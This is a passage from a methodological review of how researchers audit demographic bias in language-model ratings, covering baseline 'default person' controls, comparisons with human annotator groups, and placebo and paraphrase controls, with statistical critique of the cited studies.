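
The appendix gives each model's control means for race, gender and age separately, which provides a further check on noise. In most models the three are within half a point of each other. DeepSeek R1's are 68.74, 69.72 and 69.20, a range of almost one point. Its mean for men was 68.79, which is 0.93 below the gender control but 0.05 above the race control. How to interpret a one-point deviation in that model therefore depends on which control is used.

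### Does a small deviation reveal the default person?

Fagan and colleagues conclude that the models' baseline person is a White man in young or middle adulthood. They reason that if a model already interprets "person" in a prompt as a White man, adding "White" or "man" provides no new information and should not change the rating. They therefore treat the groups whose ratings stay close to the control as the default.

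A group whose rating doesn't deviate from the baseline is not necessarily the model's default, even if a default group would show no deviation. The rating may also stay the same because the trait is irrelevant to the question. If "left-handed person" scored the same as "person", that would not show that the model assumes everyone is left-handed.

A non-significant t-test doesn't establish that the ratings are the same, either. That requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. Young and Matthews used such tests in their pain audit, with White men as the reference. On a set of clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. Fagan and colleagues would need a similar result to support their conclusion about White men.

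Even exact equality would leave another explanation open, because a shift common to all groups can cancel an effect specific to one. GPT-4o mini's deviation was +0.20 for White people and between +4.23 and +4.88 for the other four racial groups. The model may treat an unlabelled person as White and rate the other groups as more helpful. Or any mention of race may raise its ratings by about 3.7 points, while it also rates White people about 3.5 points below the average of the five groups. Both explanations fit these five deviations equally well, so we can't tell from the ratings which is correct.

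The rule also gives strange results when applied to one model at a time. Among racial groups, GPT-4o rated American Indian people closest to its control, at −0.14, while White people were at −3.27. The default person would therefore be American Indian for GPT-4o, and the same is true for GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated women 0.48 above the control and men 2.54 below it, so its default person would be a woman.

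Tan and Lee inferred their middle-aged, white, male default speaker in the same way. This method always produces a default, because some group has to be nearest to the control. For the speaker whose lines the model wrote, "male" was nearest in only two of the five models and "female" in two others. For the person being spoken to, the nearest group was more consistently "male".

A more direct method is to have the model invent a person. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in German with eight models, using prompts free of stereotypes. Four models mostly produced women, and the other four mostly produced men. GPT-4o mostly produced women, although in the Samaritan study its ratings for men were closer to the control. Claude wrote about women 93 percent of the time. German grammar complicates the result because several models tended to match the grammatical gender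 of the words in the prompt.

Image generators also differ in which gender they depict when the prompt doesn't specify one. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and classified the faces with software. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 93.7 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6 percent of the time. The software classified the people as white in about 96 percent of pictures from both models. These models generate images rather than rate text, so the results are only indirect evidence about ratings.

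*DAIQ* (2025), an audit of whether models guess a user's demographics from a question, offers some support for a male default. It describes "male" and "White" as unmarked defaults. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's neutral answers were more similar to its answers to men than to its answers to women. However, the comparison used questions whose author the model had already guessed to be male, so the result is much less surprising.

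The case for a White default is fairly good because it doesn't rest on small deviations alone. Occhipinti and colleagues also found that ratings without a profile matched those of White annotators best. The same ratings matched men and women equally well, so the case for a male default is weak.

### How to word the control

Phrases that seem interchangeable can produce different baselines. In Balestrio's experiment, GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99.2 percent of pictures for "a human being", 92.0 percent for "an individual", 63.7 percent for "a person" and 27.5 percent for "someone". Gemini produced mostly women for all four phrases. An auditor who tried only one phrase could have reported either a male or a female default for GPT Image 1.5, depending on the phrase.

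In *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) compared control wordings for ratings. They asked models from 2023 and 2024 to rate, from 1 to 6, how likely a claim was to harm some demographic groups more than others. Some prompts told the model to answer as a man or a woman. One of the four controls was the question alone, and the other three also asked for an answer from "a neutral perspective", "a neutral person" or "an average person".

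They reasoned that a neutral opinion should fall somewhere between the opinions of men and women. Its position is

$$q = \frac{\text{neutral} - \text{women}}{\text{men} - \text{women}},$$

where 0 means that the neutral rating equals the women's rating and 1 that it equals the men's. Any value outside that range cannot be a mixture of the two. The same formula works for the Samaritan data, where it gives 0.16 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.65 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku rated both men and women above the plain "person", so no mixture of its ratings for men and women could produce its control.

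Neumann and colleagues tested four models on four divisive topics with each of four controls, 64 combinations in all. The neutral rating was compatible with a mixture in only about 20 percent of them. The bare question passed this test in 4 of its 16 cases, "neutral perspective" in 3, "neutral person" in 2 and "average person" in 4. The wording affected individual results. For claims about LGBTQ issues, Amazon's Titan model passed with the bare question and "neutral perspective" but failed with the other two controls.

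Neumann and colleagues treat a failure as a logical inconsistency, meaning that at least one of the three sets of opinions must be wrong. An instruction to answer as a man or a woman can also produce this pattern by moving both ratings away from the control in the same direction. Some of the ranges were also very narrow. Llama 3's average ratings for men and women differed by only 0.06 points on abortion claims, so a neutral rating could easily fall outside the range.

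Another option is a control such as "a person of any gender and any race", which mentions demographics without naming a group. Comparing its ratings with those for "a person" would show how much mentioning demographics changes the rating, and comparing them with those for "a Black woman" would come closer to isolating the effect of the particular group. But the phrase might also cue the model to be fair, so it is better used alongside the plain control than in place of it.

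With longer cues, the control also has to match their length and content. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés and added a section of activities and interests that hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. Either the résumé without the section or the résumé with a version free of such hints could serve as the baseline. Nine models had to choose between each résumé with the section and the one without it.

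The models chose the résumé with the neutral section 64.8 percent of the time, and those with an ethnic or cultural section between 58.8 and 63.4 percent of the time. The résumé without the section would win half the time if the section made no difference. All five groups gained between 8.8 and 13.4 percentage points relative to that baseline, but lost between 1.4 and 6.0 points relative to the neutral section. The choice of baseline changed the sign of every group's result but not the gaps between groups.

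That preference was very weak, and forcing the models to choose had made it look important. Most of it disappeared when Chen and Xiao let the models declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94 percent of the time. When the models instead scored each résumé from 0 to 100, any shared difference between the minority groups and the Anglo group was below 0.13 points.

### Prestige in model peer review

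Academic peer review has a ready-made baseline, because many journals and conferences hide authors' identities from reviewers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) used this baseline to test whether models favour prestigious institutions. Two open-weight models reviewed 165 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference and scored them from 1 to 10. The models saw each paper in three versions: one without its authors' identities, one with affiliations to highly ranked universities, and one with affiliations to invented institutions whose names suggested they were small. Alharbi averaged three runs for each score.

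| Model | Blinded | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 (+0.01) | 7.38 (−0.05) |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 (+0.02) | 7.08 (−0.03) |

The deviations, in brackets, are tiny. The design makes a null result credible because each paper is its own control, the repeated runs reduce noise, and the papers postdate both models' training data. The scores could also change with the input, since showing Qwen the figures as well as the text raised its scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points, at least ten times the effect of any change in affiliation.

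The result still doesn't prove that prestige has no effect on scores. In both models the high-prestige score was the highest and the low-prestige score the lowest, with gaps of 0.06 and 0.05. Alharbi gives no confidence interval for these gaps. The odds ratios the study reports, 1.09 and 1.04 with non-significant p-values, are for how often the models noticed errors planted in the papers. If the difference between a paper's high- and low-prestige scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error over 165 papers would be 0.02, so a gap of 0.06 would be statistically significant, but it would not be if the standard deviation were 0.6.

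A more serious limitation is that the scores hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Both models, given only the text, scored every category of paper between 7.0 and 7.2. A model that barely responds to a paper's quality may also fail to respond to its authors' prestige, and one that used more of the scale might show a bias that these scores don't. The models had also never encountered the invented institutions and may have treated them as unknown instead of low in prestige.

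## Comparisons of the unprompted rating with human raters

Fagan and colleagues inferred a default person from the models' ratings alone. Some datasets record the race, sex, age and education of the people who rated each text, so researchers can also check which groups' ratings the unprompted baseline matches. If the baseline matches one group better than another, it isn't a neutral zero point for audits in which the model rates on behalf of a group.

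Much of this evidence comes from one dataset, POPQUORN, which Pei (2023) presents in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, a sample representative of the US population in sex, age and race. Among other tasks, they rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments and the politeness of 3,718 emails, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Each comment has 8.7 ratings on average, and each email has 6.7.

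### Baseline prediction error

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, used these ratings to check which groups the models' answers were closest to. They asked nine models how "a person" would rate each text, then compared the answer with the average rating from each group of people. If $h_{i,g}$ is group $g$'s average rating of item $i$, the baseline prediction error is

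$$E_{i,g} = |r_{i,0} - h_{i,g}|.$$

For politeness, all nine models had larger errors for Black and Asian raters than for White raters, by 0.07 to 0.27 points. For offensiveness, GPT-4's error was 0.22 points larger for Black raters than for White raters, but two of the nine models showed no significant difference and one had a slightly smaller error for Black raters. Gender differences never exceeded 0.07 points on either task.

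Part of the racial gap probably comes from the difference in the number of raters. A typical comment has six or seven White raters but only one or two Black raters, if it has any. Suppose individual ratings vary around a comment's true average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error is then 0.41 for an average of six ratings and 0.71 for an average of two. Even a model that predicted both groups' true averages perfectly would have an average absolute error of 0.33 for the group with six raters and 0.56 for the group with two. If the model also made errors of its own, this false gap would be smaller but would not disappear.

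The results for Asian raters suggest that this happened. Their average offensiveness rating was only 0.04 points above White raters' average, while Black raters' average was 0.23 points above it. Yet GPT-4's error was 0.22 points larger for both groups than for White raters. The gap for Black raters is not all noise, however. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) used individual ratings instead of group averages and still found a gap of about 0.2 points for offensiveness.

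### The default rater in 23 models

Occhipinti and colleagues used the same comments and emails and added 1,992 tweets that people had rated for intimacy. In total, they had 43,402 ratings, about six per text, from 971 people. Of their 23 models, 11 were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 12 were instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions.

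The comparison uses whole distributions of ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. For example, four men and four women rated the Reddit comment about male politicians, and both groups averaged 2.5. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, while the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5.

The Earth Mover's Distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into another. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of ratings at or below $k$ in the two distributions, the distance and the resulting match score are

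$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}.$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a difference of 0.01 equals moving 4 percent of the ratings by one step. For the Reddit comment, Llama 70B's unprompted ratings score 0.76 against the men's ratings and 0.64 against the women's. A man's profile raises the score against men to 0.91, but a woman's profile raises the score against women only to 0.67. When only the averages are compared, the woman's profile makes the match worse, moving the model's average from 0.97 above the women's average to 1.30 below it.

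Across the three tasks, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. The average gap in score between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, or about 0.36 and 0.19 of a step. Every model was closest to college-educated raters. The difference between men and women averaged less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

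Some of the results behind these averages differ between tasks. On offensiveness, the White–Black gap in instruction-tuned models was smaller, at 0.023, and 9 of the 12 models were closest to people with a high-school education or less.

The number of raters affects this measure too, mainly for base models. If two groups have identical opinions, with half choosing 2 and half choosing 3, a model that predicts exactly that split scores 1 against a large group but 0.875 against a group with a single rater, whose answer must be either 2 or 3. This false gap of 0.125 is larger than any average racial gap in the study. A model that puts all its probability on one answer would score the same on average against both groups, and instruction-tuned models come much closer to doing this than base models.

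Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text. Most of the base models' gaps disappeared and a few changed sign. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps shrank but remained positive in every model. The order of the groups is therefore fairly reliable for instruction-tuned models, but the size of the gaps is not.

### What adding a profile changed

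A demographic profile brought the ratings of 10 of the 11 base models closer to those of the group it named. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it moved five closer and five further away and left two unchanged, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average combined gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles improved the instruction-tuned models' match with White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They worsened it for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087, about a third of a step, for Black women.

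The table below compares each group's real difference from the average of all raters with the deviation score its profile produced in instruction-tuned models. The values are converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Profile | Offensiveness, people | Offensiveness, models | Politeness, people | Politeness, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
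| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Man | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Woman | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

On offensiveness, the Black profile moved the ratings in the right direction but about 50 percent too far. The woman's profile raised the ratings by 0.16, although women's ratings hardly differed from the average. On politeness, Black raters gave slightly higher ratings than White raters, while the models rated emails about 0.2 points lower with a Black profile than with a White one.

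A deviation score that equalled the group's real difference would be correct only if the baseline matched the average of all raters. Let $b$ be the model's average baseline rating, $h$ the average of all human ratings and $h_g$ that of group $g$. The deviation needed to reach the group's average is

$$h_g - b = (h - b) + (h_g - h).$$

The first term corrects the model's general error and is the same for every group. The second is the group's real difference. On politeness, the 23 models' baseline ratings averaged about 2.5 and human ratings averaged about 3.3, so the first term is +0.8. The second is only +0.11 for Black raters.

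Almost any profile that raised politeness ratings therefore improved the match with human ratings, whether or not the model encoded any information about the group. Across models and profiles, the change in rating correlated with the improvement in match at +0.75 for politeness and −0.93 for offensiveness, where increases usually moved ratings away from people's. An auditor who sees a better match after adding a profile still needs to check whether the gaps between groups have improved.

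Without a profile, larger models matched human raters better than smaller ones did, but model size had almost no correlation with how much a profile helped. The prompt's wording mattered more than size. When the prompt presented the profile as the model's own answer in an interview, the profile's average effect on instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups.

Sun and colleagues had already found a similar imbalance for offensiveness. Naming a White person reduced the error for White raters in eight of nine models. Naming a Black person reduced the error for Black raters in three models, increased it in three and made no clear difference in the other three.

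One of those three improvements, in GPT-3.5, is hard to interpret because the model gave no valid rating in 71 percent of cases when the prompt named a Black person, compared with 1.3 percent without an identity cue. The comments it still rated may have been unusually mild, in which case the two error rates describe different sets of comments.

### Adding more attributes

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested whether a fuller demographic profile produces a better match with human raters. They used five small open-weight models and every combination of the attributes in five datasets. For the four tasks with ordered ratings, they measured agreement by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

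Agreement with human raters was usually highest when the prompt included one to three demographic attributes. For toxicity, Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 without demographics to 0.323 with sexual orientation and political affiliation, then fell to 0.271 with all eight attributes. But for politeness, four of the five models agreed most with human raters when the prompt contained no demographics.

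Choosing the best combination of attributes exaggerates the advantage of short profiles over the full one. Eight attributes give 56 combinations of three but only one of all eight, so three-attribute profiles have many more chances to score well by luck. Luck alone would favour four attributes, which have 70 combinations, so it doesn't fully explain a peak at one to three. Comparing the full profile directly with the baseline avoids this problem. For toxicity, the full profile was clearly better than the baseline in one model, clearly worse in another and about the same in three. For politeness, it was worse in four of the five.

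The baseline prompt also differed from the demographic prompts in telling the model to rate the text rather than asking how a particular person would rate it. With any single demographic attribute in the prompt, DeepSeek's kappa for politeness fell from 0.244 to between 0.101 and 0.137. The drop was similar for every attribute, which suggests that the change in the question caused much of it. A baseline asking how "a person" would rate the text, as in Sun and colleagues' study, would have separated the effect of the question from the effect of the attributes.

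### Two meanings of "default"

Schäfer and colleagues point out that a model's "default" demographic can mean either the group whose human ratings the unprompted baseline most resembles or the group whose cue changes the model's rating least. Fagan and colleagues used the second meaning for their White male default, and the human comparisons above use the first.

A model's unprompted rating, or baseline, can be closest to one group's human ratings even when another group's cue changes it least, because measuring that change involves no human ratings. Suppose the baseline is 2.0, and the average human rating is 2.1 in group A and 2.6 in group B. The model gives 2.5 with a cue for A and 2.0 with a cue for B. Its baseline is closer to A's ratings, but B's cue changes it less, perhaps because the model has not learned how B's ratings differ. The two measures are certain to agree only if the model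 correctly predicts each group's ratings when given that group's cue.

Occhipinti and colleagues' results differ depending on whether a model's default is inferred from the profile that changes its rating least or from the human raters it matches best. On politeness, the Black profile changed the instruction-tuned models' average rating by 0.01 and the White profile by 0.20, which suggests a Black default, although shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in these averages over models. But all 12 models' unprompted politeness ratings matched White raters better than Black raters. For gender, the smallest change on offensiveness suggests a male default, while the comparison with human ratings shows almost no preference.

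### How far the White default generalizes

Results on other datasets are less consistent. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three models gave exactly the same label as individual raters in four datasets. The models agreed more with White raters on both POPQUORN tasks but more with non-White raters on the NLPositionality dataset. The estimated probability of agreement ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups. The amount of disagreement among raters about a text predicted the models' agreement with individual raters far better than the raters' demographics did.

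*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined about 220,000 ratings of offensive language and hate speech in five datasets. The only consistent finding was that two models' ratings correlated less with Black raters' averages than with White raters'. Uneven numbers of raters may explain part of this difference. In NLPositionality, GPT-4o mini's correlations were 0.66 with White, 0.65 with Asian, 0.59 with Hispanic and 0.41 with Black raters, and the groups' shares of the data followed the same order.

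A dataset in which everyone rates every item avoids the problem of missing ratings. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used one to test whether replacing one person's rating with a model's would noticeably reduce agreement among raters. Four models passed with all raters included, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. This shows that a good match with raters overall doesn't guarantee a good match with each group. The failures don't prove that the other three models misrepresent those groups, because a model can also fail this test when the evidence is too weak.

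The differences between groups of raters are also small, which limits what can be concluded from which group a model is closest to. In POPQUORN, White, Black and Asian raters gave average politeness ratings of 3.30, 3.40 and 3.20, while the models' general error was about 0.8. A model that rates every email too low will tend to be closest to whichever group gives the lowest ratings. This may be why half the instruction-tuned models matched Asian raters best on politeness. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that the largest differences in POPQUORN were between age groups, and the 23 models had no common default for age.

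Even if a model's ratings clearly resembled those of White raters, this would not show how the model treats White people. A model could agree with Black raters about which comments are offensive and still give a lower score to a résumé with a Black applicant's name.

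## Placebo and paraphrase controls

Adding "Race: Black" to a patient description also makes the prompt longer and puts new words between the description and the question, so part of a deviation score may come from the edit itself rather than from the group.

Adding a demographic phrase to a prompt can change a model's rating because of the group it names or because the prompt has changed at all. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows why these effects are hard to separate. Nine open-weight models rated 352 emergency visits by children on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, first without background information and then with one phrase of it. Adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, but adding "White" changed 15.9 percent, and giving the patient's language as English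 changed 19.0 percent. Much of the change may come from adding any phrase at all. However, "White" and "English" are also identity cues, so measuring the effect of the edit alone requires a phrase unrelated to any group.

Auditors have tried placebo controls, which replace the demographic details with irrelevant personal ones, and paraphrase controls, which reword the item while keeping its meaning.

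### House numbers and zodiac signs

Schäfer and colleagues tested placebo prompts on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models rated POPQUORN's Reddit comments for offensiveness and its emails for politeness. Each text came with ratings from three people. Each demographic prompt gave the model one of these people's gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo prompt instead gave a random height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and thing the person enjoys, such as food or sleep.

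Schäfer and colleagues used two baselines. One was the bare question, and the other told the model that it was a person "of any gender, any race, any age", with any occupation and education. They averaged over the two because the results were similar.

The table shows how far the ratings moved from the baseline on average, ignoring direction. The placebo column averages the figures that the paper's appendix lists for each placebo detail.

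| Task and model | Demographic profile | Placebo profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Offensiveness, Claude | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Politeness, GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Politeness, Claude | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In three of the four rows, a house number and a zodiac sign moved the ratings at least as much as race, gender and age did. Schäfer and colleagues explain that absolute values count every fluctuation, in either direction. Suppose a placebo changes 24 percent of ratings by one step, half of them up and half down, while a demographic cue changes 19 percent by one step, all of them up. The placebo has the larger average absolute change, 0.24 against 0.19, but its average signed change is zero, while the cue's is +0.19. Schäfer and colleagues don't report signed changes, so readers can't tell from the published results whether this happened.

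They nevertheless conclude that demographic prompts have more systematic effects, because the size of the change depended on the demographic details but hardly on the placebo ones. The appendix results for offensiveness in GPT-4o don't support this. The change was 0.18 for men and 0.20 for women, and 0.18 for White and 0.22 for Black profiles. It varied more with height, from 0.20 at 170 cm to 0.28 at 190 cm. The largest change for a demographic group with at least 100 ratings was 0.29, for non-binary people, the same as for the zodiac sign Cancer.

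The conclusion is better supported for age and politeness in Claude. The change grew fairly steadily from 0.16 for people aged 18 to 24 to 0.26 for those over 65, with more than 800 ratings in every age group. The placebo values for the same task ranged from 0.16 to 0.21 with no visible trend.

Each prompt ran only once, with the models' default settings, and some ratings would probably change if the same prompt ran again. The placebo column therefore includes this random variation as well as the effect of the added words.

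Schäfer and colleagues' comparison with human raters avoids the problem because it uses only the baseline ratings, which involve no cue. They found a gap for Black raters of about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 points on politeness. On offensiveness, the models' distance from raters also grew by roughly 0.01 points per year of age. On politeness, the models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from raters who had not finished high school than from other education groups, but only 76 of the 11,151 ratings came from that group. Gender made no significant difference. Together, all the demographic traits explained less than 2 percent of the variation in distance.

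### Paraphrases with the same amount of editing

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, base their case for a control on causal inference, the theory of when a comparison shows cause and effect. A researcher can change a patient's gender in a prompt only by changing words, and many different wordings are possible. Speaking of "the effect of gender" assumes that they all have the same effect, which epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance. If this assumption fails, each edit is a compound treatment, which combines the attribute with the words that express it. As described earlier, the direction of racial bias depended on the demographic cue in about a third of cases, which suggests that the assumption fails.

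One remedy is to define the cue so narrowly that only one wording fits, and another is to try many wordings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead compared the cue with an edit that should have no effect.

The method first measures the share of the prompt's tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) that the gender edit changes. A language model then rewords the original text, changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. In one patient's 58-token message, the gender edit changed one token, so the paraphrase replaced only "somewhat" with "fairly" in "a somewhat intense ache".

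The paraphrase should change about as much text as the demographic cue, because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded tokens from 5 to 60 percent, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent on one medical question and from 5 to 13 percent on another. A paraphrase that changed much more text than the cue would therefore understate the cue's effect, and one that changed much less would overstate it.

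The test compares the two edits item by item. Let $d$ measure how far an edit moves the model's answer probabilities. For original prompt $p_i$, cued version $p_i'$ and paraphrase $p_i''$, the excess change is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'').$$

A paired t-test then checks whether the average excess is above zero. The main choice for $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and at most 1. It registers a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent, which a flip rate misses because the answer is still "yes".

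Swapping the patient's gender in 919 diagnosis questions from the MedQA benchmark changed 14.9 percent of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Paraphrasing the questions changed 14.1 percent. Without the paraphrase control, an auditor might have reported that gender alters one diagnosis in seven.

The difference of 0.8 points was not significant, but its p-value of 0.27 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a true excess of 3 points is also compatible with the data. In a larger DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the excess was significant, at 7.4 percent for gender compared with 6.0 percent for paraphrases. Both results are consistent with a small effect of gender on top of a larger general instability.

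Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. For each of 100 patients, two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Edits to the text swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or added colourful language such as "really" and exclamation marks. Combining the models, questions and edits with five measures of change gave 120 tests, of which five were significant after correction. All five were for colourful language in the smaller model, and none of the 60 gender tests was significant.

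Removing gender is the edit most like a deviation score, because it compares a text that reveals the patient's gender with one that doesn't. In the smaller model, removing gender changed slightly fewer answers than paraphrasing on all three questions.

When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", 87 percent of the smaller model's answers changed, as did 96 percent of the larger model's. Making the patient a year older changed the answers to that question barely more than paraphrasing did. These checks show that the test detects very large effects and rarely produces false ones, but a typical demographic bias lies between these two extremes.

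### Signed and unsigned measures

The result also depends on whether the measure records the direction of the change. In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, telling Qwen2.5-7B that a child had stable housing changed 18.8 percent of the ratings, and telling it that the child was homeless or had unstable housing changed 18.2 percent. These flip rates are nearly equal, but the ratings mostly moved in opposite directions. With stable housing, 18.2 percent of the ratings became less urgent and 0.6 percent more urgent, while with homelessness or unstable housing, 2.6 percent became less urgent and 15.6 percent more urgent.

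A model's ratings can also change often with almost no average shift up or down. Across all the background phrases in the audit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed 40.8 percent of its ratings, although it always gave the same answer when the prompt stayed the same. The average size of the change was 0.68 levels, counting unchanged ratings as zero, but the average signed change was −0.009 because almost equal numbers of ratings rose and fell. The signed average pools phrases that may have opposite effects, so it doesn't rule out bias in any one of them.

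Yang and colleagues found a clear directional bias in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models to read 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and name each person's profession. They measured the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Changing a biography from a man's to a woman's lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, with a p-value far below one in a billion. For an undecided model, this would cut the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 percent.

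The models' log-odds were rarely near zero and typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 almost never changed the answer. In the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but the signed effect was as clear as before.

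Half the biographies were changed from a man's to a woman's, and the other half from a woman's to a man's. The analysis looks for effects with opposite signs in the two halves, so its result is the gap between the groups, excluding the shift common to both halves.

Unsigned measures discard the direction of a change, which can make a consistent shift much harder to detect. Suppose paraphrases change an item's rating by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a cue causes the same scatter plus a constant rise of 0.15 points. With 100 items, the average signed difference between cue and paraphrase is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.07, or about two standard errors from zero. The average squared change is 0.25 for paraphrases and 0.27 for the cue, a difference of less than half a standard error. The unsigned comparison would need about 2,400 items to give equally strong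 evidence.

Yang and colleagues' simulations don't address this weakness. They added random noise to a model's log-odds for both edits, and further noise for the cue only. The Jensen–Shannon divergence detected the further noise far more often than flip rates did. Without that noise, the tests gave false alarms about 4 percent of the time, close to the intended 5. But the further noise averaged zero, so the simulated cue made the answers more erratic without favouring any group. The simulations therefore show that the divergence detects extra scatter well, but not how well it detects a small, consistent bias against a group.

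This gap matters for Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023 to test for discrimination. The reanalysis compared 14 profiles with a white 60-year-old man in 70 scenarios. In Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, enough to move an even chance to 73 percent. Describing the person as non-binary raised them by 0.70, and giving an age of 100 lowered them by 0.72. None of the 14 contrasts was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

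The reanalysis used only unsigned tests. Yang and colleagues answer that each contrast compares a category with one reference profile, so their directional method applies less directly than it does to biographies that change in both directions. They also note that the result holds for their most sensitive measures. However, one could still subtract each paraphrase's signed effect from the cue's. If paraphrases moved decisions up and down about equally, an average shift of 1.00 might stand out clearly.

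All six race and gender contrasts were positive in both models. This agreement is weak evidence that the models favour the groups compared with the reference profile, because all six contrasts use that same profile, just as deviation scores share a baseline.

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, got different results from signed and absolute measures of the same data. Ten models scored 362 test items for stereotypes, in English and in seven other languages, and Kumar compared the effect of translating an item with that of rewording it in English. In a signed test, translation into Hindi, Korean and Swahili lowered the stereotype score clearly more than rewording did, and translation into Arabic, Chinese and French lowered it marginally more. When Kumar compared absolute differences between averages instead, only Hindi and Swahili clearly exceeded the noise floor.

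### Is a paraphrase the right comparison?

Any rewording of a medical text may change its meaning slightly, for instance by making a symptom sound milder. The paraphrases would then cause real changes in diagnosis, and a cue's effect would have to exceed those changes as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say it makes their test conservative. They therefore take a null result to mean that a cue's effect is indistinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing, not that the cue has no effect.

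Equal length also doesn't make two edits equally important. The program that writes the paraphrase can choose an inconspicuous word such as "somewhat", while a gender edit has to change the words that mark gender. Long edits are difficult to match. For gender edits, 98 percent of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, but for edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22 percent did. The rest all changed too little, which makes the long edits look more influential than they are.

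Yang and colleagues also added a fixed sentence as a control, "A family member came with me to the appointment." On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed the larger Llama model's answers 10 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a paraphrase did. The effects of the gender edits did not differ significantly from those of either control.

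A third option is to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly and check whether the cue changes the answers more than chance does. It did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two for swapped gender in the larger model. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests also use different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference.

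Kumar shows that the noise floor depends on how the items are reworded. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.002 when a program translated the items into German and back, and 0.010 with Japanese. On a subset of 92 items, the German floor was 0.030, while rewording by a language model gave 0.005. Much of this is sampling error, which keeps the floor above zero just as it does the absolute deviations discussed earlier. This kind of floor shrinks as the number of items grows, unlike the average absolute change that Schäfer and colleagues report. A noise floor from one study therefore can't serve as a threshold for another with a different number of items or a different measure.

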